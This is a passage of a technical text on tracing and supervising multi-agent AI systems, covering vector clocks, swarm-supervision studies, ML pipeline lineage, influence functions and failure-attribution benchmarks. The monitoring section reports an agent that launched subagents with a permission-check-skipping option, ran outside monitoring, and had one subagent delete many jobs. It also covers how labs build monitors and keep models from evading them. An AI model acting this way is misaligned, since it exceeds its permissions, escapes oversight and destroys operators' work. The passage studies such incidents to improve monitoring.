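Many companies can do without the algorithm. If all jobs are in one database, and an agent can take over a job only by changing its row there, a single consistent read of the table shows exactly one owner for each job. This is probably the better choice for the sales report. However, the table doesn't show whether the owner is working on the job. As Lamport points out, only physical time can distinguish a failed process from one that is pausing between events. A worker that has waited forty seconds for a model may get its answer in the next second or never. The status page can show how long the worker has been silent, but someone has to decide when to treat it as failed.

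### What a complete order costs

A snapshot gives one consistent picture, but some readers also want to tell from the timestamps of any two events in a run whether one happened before the other. Vector clocks make this possible by giving each process a list of counters, one for every process in the system. A process adds one to its own counter at each event and attaches the whole list to every message it sends. The receiver updates its own list by keeping the higher number for each entry, then adds one to its own counter.

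If worker 17's list is (2, 0, 0) when it sends the chart, and worker 23's is (0, 3, 0) before it receives the chart, worker 23's list becomes (2, 4, 0) on receipt. No entry in (2, 0, 0) exceeds the matching entry in (2, 4, 0), so the sending happened before the receipt. An event on a third agent with the list (0, 0, 5) is concurrent with both, because its third entry is higher than theirs and its first entry is lower.

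With forty agents, every message needs a clock of forty counters. Charron-Bost showed in *Concerning the size of clocks* (1990) that smaller clocks do not work if all one knows is the number of processes, and returned to the subject in *Concerning the Size of Logical Clocks in Distributed Systems* (1991).

An example with three agents shows why. A, B and C each write a note. Then A reads B's note, B reads C's and C reads A's. A's reading comes after the notes by A and B but is concurrent with C's note. For the timestamps to show this, C's note must have a higher number than A's reading in some entry. A's reading has at least as high a number there as the notes by A and B, so C's note has the highest number of the three notes in that entry. By the same argument, A's note and B's note each have the highest number in some entry. Only one note can be highest in each entry, so the timestamps need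 at least three entries. The same argument shows that n agents need at least n entries, if each agent reads every other agent's note but one and no two leave out the same note.

With one eight-byte counter per agent, each message's timestamp takes a trivial 320 bytes for forty agents, but 80 kilobytes for 10,000. Over the 2.7 million messages of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, timestamps of the larger size would add 216 gigabytes to roughly half a terabyte of output text. *Plausible clocks* describes timestamps whose size does not depend on the number of processes, and which order events with good but imperfect accuracy.

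The lower bound applies only when the order of two events must be determined from their timestamps alone. If the trace store records when every message was sent and received, software can work out the order afterwards by following the links, so no event or message has to carry a long list. Vector clocks are worth the overhead when an agent has to decide immediately whether two pieces of work conflict.

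Ten independent agents with ten states each can be in 10<sup>10</sup>, or ten billion, joint states, and forty such agents can be in 10<sup>40</sup>. A program that checked a billion combinations a second would take ten seconds for ten agents and more than 10<sup>23</sup> years for forty. Fewer combinations can occur in practice because real agents constrain one another. For example, a checker cannot approve a draft that does not exist. The number of combinations matters to someone who wants to rule out every dangerous one in advance, but a status page for forty agents only has to show the current combination, which takes forty entries.

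### How many agents one person can follow

Forty correct entries still have to fit into someone's attention. Researchers on human–robot interaction use a short formula to estimate how many robots one person can handle, a number they call the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time is how long a person must spend on it before it can carry on alone. Fan-out is the number of agents one person can handle. If each agent works for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 600 ÷ 30 + 1 = 21, because after attending to one agent, the person has time to attend to twenty others before the first needs attention again.

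A person spends part of each visit finding out what the agent has been doing. If a poor status page adds a minute of reading, the interaction time rises to 90 seconds and the fan-out falls to seven. This fits Davenport's guess that people can keep track of fewer than ten agents. At 30 seconds a visit, one person could attend to 10,000 agents only if each could work alone for about 83 hours, nearly as long as the whole search for the Navier–Stokes proof.

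The formula assumes that agents need help one at a time. When ten of them get stuck on the same broken table in the same minute, nine have to wait, and the person may have forgotten the details of the last one by the time they get to it. The formula also assumes that each agent needs a separate visit. People who can direct a group with one instruction can manage many more agents than it predicts, as the US military found with robots.

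### One commander and a hundred vehicles

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a program called OFFSET in which swarms of small drones and ground robots searched mock towns for targets. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured the workload of two commanders, who mostly took turns, at the program's last field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The exercise used up to 139 drones, 44 ground robots and 100 simulated vehicles, though not all in every shift.

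The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and could not see the town directly. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and surrounding noise, and software used these to estimate workload every five seconds. Over 12 shifts it produced 12,181 usable estimates, of which 377 (3.1 percent) were above the overload threshold. The commanders completed their missions, and Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with an unqualified yes.

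The commanders managed this by rarely dealing with single vehicles. The display grouped vehicles by task. When a commander ordered a survey of a building, dispatching software chose nearby vehicles with suitable cameras. Plans prepared before the mission could launch dozens of vehicles on one signal. A vehicle blocked by traffic tried to find a way out before the commander stepped in.

Issuing orders could overload a commander, but the worst overloads came when a commander had to work out the state of individual vehicles. During a demonstration for visitors on 16 November, with 91 physical vehicles, the highest workload estimate of the shift came seven minutes in. The commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked, and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been knocked out by simulated enemies, since drones flew home in either case. The longest overload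 that day lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was assessing how many vehicles were still active, how many were out of action and how many drones needed new batteries.

A status page for AI agents can be ambiguous in the same way. An agent labelled "idle" may have finished, given up or be waiting for someone's reply, and each calls for a different response. The OFFSET analysis also counts *tasked* and *active* vehicles separately, because a vehicle could have a task and fail to carry it out. Likewise, if forty AI agents have assigned jobs, some of them may not be working.

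The commander's display also showed, on each vehicle's summary, whether its data were up to date. This was useful because the vehicles needed a clear line of sight to a radio base station and regularly lost contact. Without this indicator, a commander could mistake a vehicle's last known position for its current one. For agents, a line such as "last update 40 seconds ago" would serve the same purpose.

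The study offers encouraging evidence of what skilled people can do with a good interface, but only weak evidence of what an ordinary manager could do. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. Other team members changed batteries, watched for safety and ran the dispatcher. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload from an existing model, which is a serious gap because the job is largely visual. Stress probably raised some of the other estimates. On the visitors' day, 16 percent of the estimates were in the overload range during the first 35 minutes, compared with under 5 percent afterwards.

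It is less clear what people want explained about a swarm. Researchers who surveyed 26 swarm experts noted that the field lacked basic work on which questions an explainable swarm should answer. Another group used interviews and a questionnaire to collect the questions that specialists ask about software for planning many robots' paths. Specialists are a sensible starting point because they have seen the systems fail, but a manager with a sales report may ask different questions.

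*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* addresses the problem that detailed explanations tend to overload people who supervise several robots and worsen their understanding of the situation. It reports tests of interface designs with both inexperienced and expert drone operators. For the forty agents, a reasonable design would show one line per group of agents with the same task, put blocked and silent agents at the top, and keep everything else one click away.

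### Letting models do the watching

A language model can summarize a swarm's activities in plain language. In a demonstration in *LLM2Swarm* (2024), an operator asks a robot for information, and the robot returns a concise, correct account of all interactions. This was a single demonstration, so separate tests are needed to show whether such summaries are generally accurate.

Even a truthful summariser can misreport what agents are doing if it reads their logs at different times. Suppose a model takes a minute to read forty logs one after another, and worker 17 hands a chart to worker 23 during that minute. The model may find the chart in both logs and report that two agents are duplicating work. The software should take a consistent snapshot first and give the model that to summarise. The summary should also include the time of the snapshot, since the agents will have kept working while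 the model was writing.

AI companies run too many agents for anyone to follow on a display, so they use software to detect and report signs of trouble. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the company's internal system. The first layer consists of activation probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity. Next come a reviewer model, an agent that investigates, a further stage of automated investigation, and finally people who respond. OpenAI wants these responders to intervene before an incident escalates. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic.

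This kind of monitoring is narrower than a status page. It can flag one agent among thousands that seems to be exceeding its permissions, but it may report nothing about the rest. A manager who receives no alerts knows only that the detectors found nothing they were built to find, and the forty agents could still be deadlocked without misbehaving.

Anthropic reports a very large search of this type, which it ran after cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training environments, subagent logs and other sources. A first pass checked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about one in 52. Claude, Anthropic's own model, then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, which is some evidence that the method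 works, although any search can miss kinds of incident that nobody has seen before.

Anthropic was searching past transcripts, and it did not identify one of the four incidents, which dated from January 2026, until August. While assembling material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, it had come across a set of transcripts that an earlier search missed. By then it was too late to stop the agent. Software that monitors agents live has to make the same judgement from an unfinished transcript, which may not yet include the step that would make the agent's intention obvious.

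Coverage matters at least as much as speed. According to ai.rud.is (2026), which reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the cyber incidents that led to a higher misalignment rating all occurred in an area where monitoring sampled 0.2 percent of activity. If transcripts are sampled at random, an incident confined to one transcript has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled. Dapper's sampling can miss isolated incidents in the same way.

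Some agents were not in the sample at all. In a case ai.rud.is takes from the same risk report, an Anthropic employee gave an open-ended task to an agent on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The employee's AI use was neither logged nor covered by automated monitoring. Old instructions led the agent to launch subagents with an option that skips permission checks, and the monitoring did not cover them either. One subagent deleted a large number of jobs, which led people to discover the agents.

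According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has since extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, and is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a classifier to monitor them. It modified the classifier so that training would not reward a model for evading it.

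A status page that listed only monitored agents would have looked complete throughout the deletion. The best check for missing agents is to compare the page with an independent record, such as the cluster's list of running programs or the model provider's count of requests. If the forty agents on the page account for only 80 percent of the requests on the bill, somebody should find out what is making the rest.

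For the sales report, a consistent snapshot of every running agent at 9:02, when worker 17 read the forecast table, would have shown one worker reading, others writing and a coordinator waiting. It would have left out the forecasting model, the component that mattered most, because that model had finished its work during the night.

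## Tracing an output back through a production machine-learning pipeline

The agents' trace of the 4.2 million figure ends at span 04, where worker 17 read the forecast table. A production machine-learning pipeline generates that table. The pipeline is a chain of jobs that repeatedly collects data, trains a model and publishes its predictions, with little human attention.

Suppose warehouses record every shipment in a table. Each night a job joins the shipments with the list of current products and adds up the quantity shipped over the past month. The forecasting model turns that sum into a sales forecast. It learned from data in which quantities were in packs of ten, so it turns 42,000 packs into a forecast of 420,000 units. On Monday the warehouse software switched to single units. The job passed the model 420,000, and the model multiplied by ten as usual, producing a forecast of 4.2 million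 units. No job crashed and no error message appeared.

An investigator has to work back through seven stages:

| Stage | Record needed | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast table | Monday's contents and the job that wrote them | Monday's contents, because the next run replaced them |
| Prediction | The input values and the output | The input values |
| Model version | Which model was in use on Monday night | A link from the prediction to the version |
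| Training | The exact rows, code and settings | The rows, if someone has refilled the table since |
| Computed sum | The code that added up the quantities | A link from the sum to the column behind it |
| Join | The query and the versions of both tables | The rows that the join dropped or duplicated |
| Raw data | Monday's shipments and the unit of each column | The unit |

In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked 37 practitioners what they record, in seven group sessions at banks, online shops and other companies. In six sessions, participants said they tracked statistics on the model's predictions, but in only two did they track statistics on source tables, and in only one did they keep a description of the model. They therefore recorded more about the predictions, where faults come to light, than about the source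 tables and the model, where faults start. Part of this gap may come from who attended, since most participants were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and data engineers often look after the source tables. The gap still matters because the participants are the people who have to trace a bad prediction.

One team in the study spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting where source data came in. Another team's scheduling software automatically drew a graph of its data transformations, and that team quickly found the filter that had shrunk its sample. These were different faults at different companies, so the contrast at most suggests that the graph helped. In five of the seven sessions, teams had no such overview.

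Even when the right record exists, people may not connect it with the alarm. One participant's team tracked every version of its configuration but did not automatically compare the changes with shifts in the predictions.

Free tools cover much of the middle of the table. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common pairing of DVC and MLflow. DVC stores data files under fingerprints of their contents, so a saved version of the code identifies the exact bytes of every input. MLflow records the settings and results of each training run and keeps a register of model versions. Neither tool would have recorded why the warehouse software changed its unit, because the change happened before the data reached them.

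*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes how some systems combine the fingerprints of the data, code, settings and model into a single fingerprint and store it in a ledger. An auditor can then check that the model in use is the one the company approved. This method would not have raised an alarm on Monday, because the shipments table and its fingerprint change every night, whether or not anyone has touched the unit.

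### Tables, columns and rows

Engineers record lineage at the level of tables, columns or rows. Table-level lineage shows that the forecast depends on the shipments and the product list. Column-level lineage shows that it depends on `quantity` but not on `driver_name`. Row-level lineage identifies the particular shipments it depends on.

Column-level tracing suits the wrong forecast best because the whole column changed. With it, the warehouse team could also have looked up everything that depended on `quantity` before changing it. If a clerk had instead typed three extra zeros into one shipment, the investigator would need to trace individual rows.

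Software can usually tell which tables and columns an output came from by analyzing the text of the query. Tracing the output to specific rows takes more work, because software has to record them as the query runs. *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance* (2023) reports what a prototype recorded for three pipelines. For census data with 32,561 rows, the record took up 1.04 gigabytes, or about 32 kilobytes per row, and contained 9.7 million links. The prototype's designers were not aiming for efficiency, so a production system might be more efficient.

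Lineage tracking can go further and cover every variable in a Python program. *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (2025) calls this the most general approach but says it has a steep overhead in both capture and storage. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes a lower-overhead option, which is to record lineage by row and infer the history of a single cell from additional metadata.

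### Which rows contributed, and how they combined

A list of the rows behind a number leaves out how the query combined them. Take four shipments from last month, before the unit changed:

| Row | Product | Quantity (packs) |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | A | 12,000 |
| s2 | A | 9,000 |
| s3 | B | 21,000 |
| s4 | C | 5,000 |

The list of current products has two rows, p1 for product A and p2 for product B. The join keeps only shipments of products on the list, so s4 drops out and the sum is 42,000. The rows that contributed are s1, s2, s3, p1 and p2. This formula shows how they combined:

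12,000 · s1 · p1 + 9,000 · s2 · p1 + 21,000 · s3 · p2

Each row's name stands for 1 if the row is present and 0 if it is absent. With every row present, the formula gives 42,000. Without s2 it gives 33,000. Without p1 it gives 21,000, because both shipments of product A lose their match. Evaluating the formula gives these results without rerunning the query, and the list of rows alone would not be enough to calculate them.

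Suppose someone enters product A in the product list a second time, as p3. The join then matches each of product A's shipments twice, and the sum rises to 63,000. The list of contributing rows gains only one entry, which doesn't look wrong, but the formula gains two terms, 12,000 · s1 · p3 and 9,000 · s2 · p3, which make the double counting obvious.

Neither the list nor the formula contains s4, which is a weakness when the fault is a missing row. One team that Leest and colleagues interviewed took a few months to notice that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data, and the lineage of its results would have contained only correct rows.

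The change of unit would be hard to spot too, because after Monday the same rows combine in the same way, with 120,000 in place of 12,000. The investigator can use lineage to find the right column, but someone still has to compare it with an older version or know roughly how much the warehouses can ship.

An average over a million shipments also has a complete lineage, made up of all million rows, each with a weight of one millionth. At eight bytes per row, the list takes up eight megabytes and explains almost nothing. The list would be the same if every quantity were ten times too high. A single row would have to be wrong by a million to move the average by one, so no row stands out when the fault is spread over all of them.

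Splitting the rows into groups is more useful. Breaking the shipments down by warehouse and day shows a tenfold jump at every warehouse on Monday, which is not how customers behave. A team in the same study reasoned similarly when its predictions shifted for all its subgroups at once, though in different ways. The team took this as a sign of a fault inside the system, and the cause turned out to be an outage in another system it depended on.

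### Why tracing turns forensic

In practice, investigators have to infer much of an output's path through the pipeline from whatever records survive. They could look up most of it if the company had kept every version of every table and knew everyone who used them. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which draws on experience at Google, is the best-known early account of why tracing is difficult. Technical debt is the future maintenance work that engineers take on when they choose a quick solution. Machine learning adds debt that is hard to see because it is in the data. A compiler can list the code that a program depends on, but few tools at the time did the same for data.

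The simplest problem is overwriting, which erases Monday's forecast table within a day. Sculley and colleagues suggest working from a frozen copy of any input that another team controls, and switching to a newer version only after checking it. But the copies go stale, and somebody has to maintain them.

Retraining can also hide the fault. Once the model has trained on enough data in single units, it learns that one unit shipped means about one unit sold, and its forecast returns to 420,000. An investigator at that point will find a changed column and a correct forecast. If an engineer then changes the column back to packs, the model will receive 42,000 and forecast 42,000 units, a tenth of the right figure. Sculley and colleagues warn more generally that a model adapts to a badly calibrated input, so silently correcting the input can do harm.

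A pipeline's owners may also not know who uses its output. Sculley and colleagues call such users undeclared consumers, and the forty agents fit that description. Worker 17 had permission to read the forecast table, and nobody told the forecasting team that it was doing so. Even if that team noticed the jump on Tuesday morning and warned every planner it knew of, the wrong figure would still be in the sales report.

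A model can also influence the data it later learns from, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose a purchasing manager trusts the forecast and orders 4.2 million units. The warehouses push the extra stock out to the shops, and next month's shipments appear to justify another high forecast. Someone who traces the second forecast back through the shipments and the purchase order arrives at the first forecast. Loops can also run through the outside world. In an example from Sculley and colleagues, two investment companies have models that predict the stock market. A bug in one model changes the prices that the other learns from, and neither company's records would contain the link.

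*Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the traces of 3,000 pipelines at Google, which had trained more than 450,000 models in about four months. On average, a pipeline updated its models seven times a day, and about 1 percent of pipelines did so more than 100 times a day. At the average rate, a pipeline would train about 630 more models in the three months between an output and a complaint about it. Only about one model in five went into use, so the newest model at a given time was often not the one making the predictions.

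In the study, a pipeline is a plan of how operations feed into one another, and its trace records every execution and what it read and wrote. The plan may have only a few operations, but the largest trace had 6,953 nodes. Traces become tangled because training runs share data. If a pipeline trains a new model each day on the last two days of data, each day's data goes into two models. Some models also start from an earlier model's weights (warm-starting) and can inherit that model's faults.

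Xin and colleagues divided the traces into one piece per trained model, cutting the warm-start links between pieces, to make them manageable. This makes sense for counting models, but anyone tracing an inherited fault has to restore those links.

Google's platform recorded these traces automatically, which made them better than what many engineers have. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers responsible for models in production. Several had no systematic way of debugging. One spent a day and a half on a problem before finding that someone had run the code with the wrong inputs. The same engineer described parts of a pipeline that nobody touched because the main developer had left the company. Unrelated faults also tended to produce the same symptom, such as a model that did well in testing and badly as soon as it went live.

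The interviews also give a reason to be careful with engineers' explanations. One participant said that people commonly try everything and then "backfit some nice-sounding explanation for why it works".

### Facebook's search for its own data

In 2021, privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising division wrote in an internal document about personal data that they did "not have an adequate level of control and explainability" over how the company's systems used data. They could not confidently promise regulators that a given kind of data would not be used for a given purpose. They compared the situation to pouring a bottle of ink into a lake and then trying to get it back. Motherboard obtained the document in 2022.

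Facebook denied that the document showed it was breaking privacy rules, and said the document left out the company's extensive controls. But its representatives conceded to Motherboard that Facebook did not have technical control over every piece of data.

Two Facebook engineers faced similar questions under oath in March 2022, in a lawsuit over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to a report on the transcript by The Intercept (2022). A court-appointed expert, Daniel Garrie, asked what personal data some 55 of the company's subsystems held. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, did not believe any single person could answer and thought it would take "a significant team effort". When Garrie asked for a diagram, Zarashaw replied that the code was often "its own design document".

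A spokesperson for Meta, formerly Facebook, told The Intercept that it was no surprise if one engineer did not know where all user data was. That is fair, since nobody could remember every part of such a large system. But Zarashaw had also testified that diagrams of the data flows were rare, so even a team trying to locate the data would have had little to start from.

Meta (2025) has since described a lineage system that covers its websites, data warehouse and AI models. Before it could trace anything, the company had to list millions of data stores, describe their fields and label their contents, which took several years. Meta (2026) points out that if a label is wrong, every later step inherits the error.

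Meta finds links in several ways. Some tools follow data through program code without running it, which also turns up paths that the program never takes in practice. Other tools sample live requests and compare the values that enter with the values that leave. If a user enters "Buddhist" and a log contains "religion: Buddhist", the system records a link with high confidence. If a user enters two religions and the log contains only "count: 2", the values don't match, so the system keeps the pair as a low-confidence link that a person has to review.

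In the data warehouse, Meta logs queries and extracts the tables and columns from their text. For models, it reads the configuration of each training job, which names the dataset and the features. A developer who wants to trace data about religion then starts at the source and follows the links downstream, stopping at doubtful ones to decide whether they are relevant. Ruling out a table also removes everything downstream of it, which saves a lot of work but can hide relevant data if the decision is wrong. As a safeguard, developers also use a separate system that controls data flows as they happen.

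*Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026) reports that Meta's graph now has billions of links. Meta's engineers could not say in 2022 what its subsystems held, so this is good evidence that tracing data at such a scale is feasible. It is unclear how complete the graph is, because Meta measures its coverage but published no figure in its 2025 description.

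Matching input values to output values would find nothing for the sales forecast, because the number 4.2 million appears nowhere in the shipments. The query text and the training configuration would still connect the forecast with `quantity`, but they would not show what the model did with it.

### From a prediction to the training data

When the input is correct, the problem may lie in the training data. Tracing a prediction to its training data is like tracing an average over a million rows, but harder, because every example can affect every parameter during training. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) finds that most existing systems record datasets and versions but give little insight into how individual examples shape training.

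Influence functions estimate how a prediction would have changed if one training example had been missing, without training the model again:

Δf ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here f is the prediction, Δf is the change in it, θ̂ is the trained model's parameters, n is the number of training examples, and z is the example to remove. L(z, θ̂) is the model's error on that example. The symbol ∇ means the rate of change as each parameter changes, and H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training error curves around θ̂. The raised T arranges the numbers so that they multiply correctly. The formula divides the pull of z on the parameters by how strongly all the examples together limit changes to them, then multiplies the result by how much the prediction depends on the parameters.

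A forecasting model with one parameter is enough to show how this works. The model predicts sales as θ times the number of packs shipped, and it learns from three examples: 1 pack and 10 sales, 2 packs and 20 sales, and 1 pack and 16 sales. If the error is half the squared difference between predicted and actual sales, the total error is lowest at θ = 11, so the model forecasts 44 sales for 4 packs.

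To estimate the effect of removing the third example, we need three numbers. The prediction changes by 4 for each unit of θ. H is the average of the squared pack counts, (1 + 4 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2. The gradient of the third example's error is (11 − 16) × 1 = −5. The formula gives an estimated change of ⅓ × 4 × ½ × (−5), or about −3.3, which lowers the forecast to 40.7. Retraining on the other two examples gives θ = 10 and a forecast of 40. The estimated change has the right sign but is about a sixth smaller than the true change.

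H is a single number in this model, but for a model with a billion parameters it has 10<sup>18</sup> entries, which would fill four exabytes at four bytes each. Practical versions have to approximate it, for example by treating blocks of parameters as independent. They also compute a gradient for each training example they score, so scoring the whole training set takes at least as much computation as another pass through it.

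The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error and that the error curves upward in every direction around it, like a bowl. Large neural networks generally do not meet these conditions, so the estimate can be far from what retraining would give. The formula also scores each example separately. If the training data contains a thousand copies of a document, removing one copy changes very little, so each gets a low score even if together they determined the output.

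Influence functions would be the wrong tool for investigating the sales report, because the model learned correctly from correct data and the fault was in Monday's input. They would still rank the training examples, and an investigator who trusted the ranking would look for a problem in the top examples.

A simpler approach for language models is to search the training data for passages that appear word for word in the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of training tokens. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted by the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, the system can search it by repeatedly halving the range, so finding a passage among a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. It looks for the longest matching passages and ranks the documents that contain them. This requires access to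 the training data, which most makers of leading models do not publish.

Exact matching works less well when the wording changes. In preliminary tests, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compared OLMoTrace, which uses exact matching, with another method, HST, on code whose variables and functions had been renamed. OLMoTrace did better on passages of seven tokens, but on passages of more than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than HST on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name interrupts the match and leaves short fragments that many documents share.

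An exact text match shows that a passage was in the training data, but the model might have written the same sentence without it. A document can also affect an output that shares no wording with it. Influence functions address cause and effect, but only approximately. Neither method would likely settle whether Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts helped OpenAI's model with the Navier–Stokes proof. A text search might find nothing even if the drafts had helped, and the estimated influence of a few drafts among so much training data would be small and uncertain.

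### What carries over to agents

Engineers decide in advance which jobs in a pipeline feed which, so the graph stays mostly the same from one night to the next. Agents, by contrast, build their graph as they run. The coordinator decided during the run how to divide the report, and worker 17 decided to open the forecast table. Next month's agents may divide the report differently and may not open that table at all.

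Missing work is harder to notice without a plan. If the job that loads the product list fails, the pipeline's plan contains a step with no matching execution, but the agents' trace has no gap when no worker opens last year's sales ledger, because nobody had specified that a worker should.

Comparing runs is also less useful for the forty agents than for the pipeline. An investigator can put the pipeline's Monday run next to Sunday's and look for the first column that differs, but two runs of the agents would differ almost everywhere. Rerunning the pipeline also gives clearer answers. With the saved model and Monday's shipments, dividing `quantity` by ten should produce 420,000 every time, whereas a worker may write a different paragraph even if nothing has changed.

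Column lineage has no good equivalent inside an agent, because a model call, unlike a query, does not specify which parts of its input it uses. The safe assumption is that the answer depends on the whole context, but that explains little about the answer, just as listing a million rows explains little about their average.

Outside the model, the same methods work for agents as for anyone else. For example, software can identify the tables and columns an agent's database query uses. Comparing values would connect worker 17's draft with the forecast table, but it could miss a page on storage that never mentions the figure.

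Meta first asked each system to send in its own lineage records, and progress was slow. Collection went faster once Meta had built the recording into shared libraries, much as Google had done with Dapper. A company could similarly use its agents' spans to register each agent automatically as a user of every table it reads. The forecasting team would then have known on Tuesday morning that workers 17 and 23 had used Monday's forecast.

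The difference between pipelines and agents shrinks when agents maintain the pipeline. If they rewrite its jobs between Sunday and Monday, a change in the forecast may come from the new code as easily as from the data. *OOM-RL II* (2026) starts from the problem of identifying which version of a system produced a changed result when agents continually modify that system. It proposes a manifest that links each recommendation to the version running at the time and to the action that followed. An investigator would need the link to the version to tell whether Sunday's and Monday's forecasts came from the same version of the pipeline.

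## Finding which component and step caused a failure

Failure attribution means identifying the component and the step that caused a failure. An investigator who has traced the figure of 4.2 million through the agents and into the pipeline has many possible causes to consider, from the changed column to the checker that approved the report. The log doesn't show which step caused the failure, so the investigator has to infer it, either by reading the log or by changing a step and running the system again to see whether it still fails.

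### The earliest decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its usual definition. Take a failed run and replace one mistaken action with a correct one. Keep everything before it as it was, and assume that the later steps adjust and go right. If the run would then succeed, the mistake is a *decisive error*. A run can contain several, and the answer is the earliest:

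t\* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ<sup>(t)</sup>) = 0

Here τ is the failed run, τ<sup>(t)</sup> is the same run with step t corrected, and Z is 1 for failure and 0 for success. The responsible agent is the one that acted at step t\*. A mistake that doesn't affect the outcome never counts as the cause of the failure, for example if worker 12 misspells a street name and the group lead fixes it.

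To test whether models can do this, Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 systems that were trying to answer research questions. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The remaining system, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents whose 58 logs have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels and discussed those until everyone agreed.

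The study tried three ways of using a language model to read the logs. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first that looks like a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step is left.

With GPT-4o, the all-at-once method named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time. The step-by-step method found the right step most often, but only 14.2 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for random guessing. Seeing the whole log helped the model compare agents but made it harder to pick out one step. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the right step.

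The attributions were more useful in aggregate. All three methods attributed failures in Magentic-One to its web-browsing agent more often than to any other agent, and so did the experts. A company could use such counts to decide which agent to improve, even if it can't trust any single attribution.

### How much better the readers have become

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) and *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) report much higher scores on the same dataset. Luo's team gives the model the correct answer to the original question, which a developer often has when testing a system. Liao's team withholds it, to match situations where the answer isn't known yet, such as a sales forecast.

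| Method | Correct answer supplied | Right step, 126 short logs | Right step, 58 long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | no | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Step-by-step, 2025 | no | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Step-by-step, 2025 | yes | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | no | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Luo and colleagues, 2026 | yes | 54.8% | 29.3% |

Over all 184 runs, Luo's best accuracy is 46.7 percent for the step and 69.6 percent for the agent. That is a large improvement in a year and a half, but the named step is still wrong more than half the time.

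Small differences between methods mean little on the long logs, because each log accounts for 1.7 percentage points. Liao's lead of 3.45 points over the previous best method is a difference of two logs. In Luo's comparison, the highest score on the long logs, 36.2 percent, came from an earlier method, RAFFLES, run with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Failures are harder to locate in longer runs. LongRCA, another benchmark, has 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps, compared with 6,000 steps for the sales report. On LongRCA, Luo's method finds the exact step in 23.6 percent of runs and comes within five steps in 36.2 percent. Its average miss is about 35 steps.

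A stronger model doesn't reliably attribute failures more accurately. In *SIRCA*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran their method with five recent models and found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its attribution accuracy. Liao's method did best with GPT-4o, which is older than the three open-weight models also tested. The method's prompts may suit GPT-4o better.

Some published scores are far higher. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to find the faulty step from the internal activity of a language model reading the log. The network scored 91.4 percent on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, after training on other runs from that benchmark. On the original Who&When, after training on a separate dataset, it scored 45.4 percent on short logs and 33.3 percent on long ones. The gap suggests that much of the higher score comes from patterns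 specific to Who&When Pro.

Such patterns can be very simple. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested a rule that always picks the last step as the cause, without reading anything. The rule was right 67 to 96 percent of the time where most failures consisted of something the agent left undone, because the last step is usually where the agent gave up. It did no better than chance on failures whose decisive step a rerun could confirm. Any accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the score of a rule like this for comparison.

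### Listing every error

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether models can find and classify every error in a trace. Its 148 traces contain 1,987 spans in OpenTelemetry's format. Four annotators marked 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trace, and sorted them into reasoning errors (such as inventing a tool's output), planning and coordination errors (such as repeating the same call) and execution errors (such as exceeding a service's rate limit).

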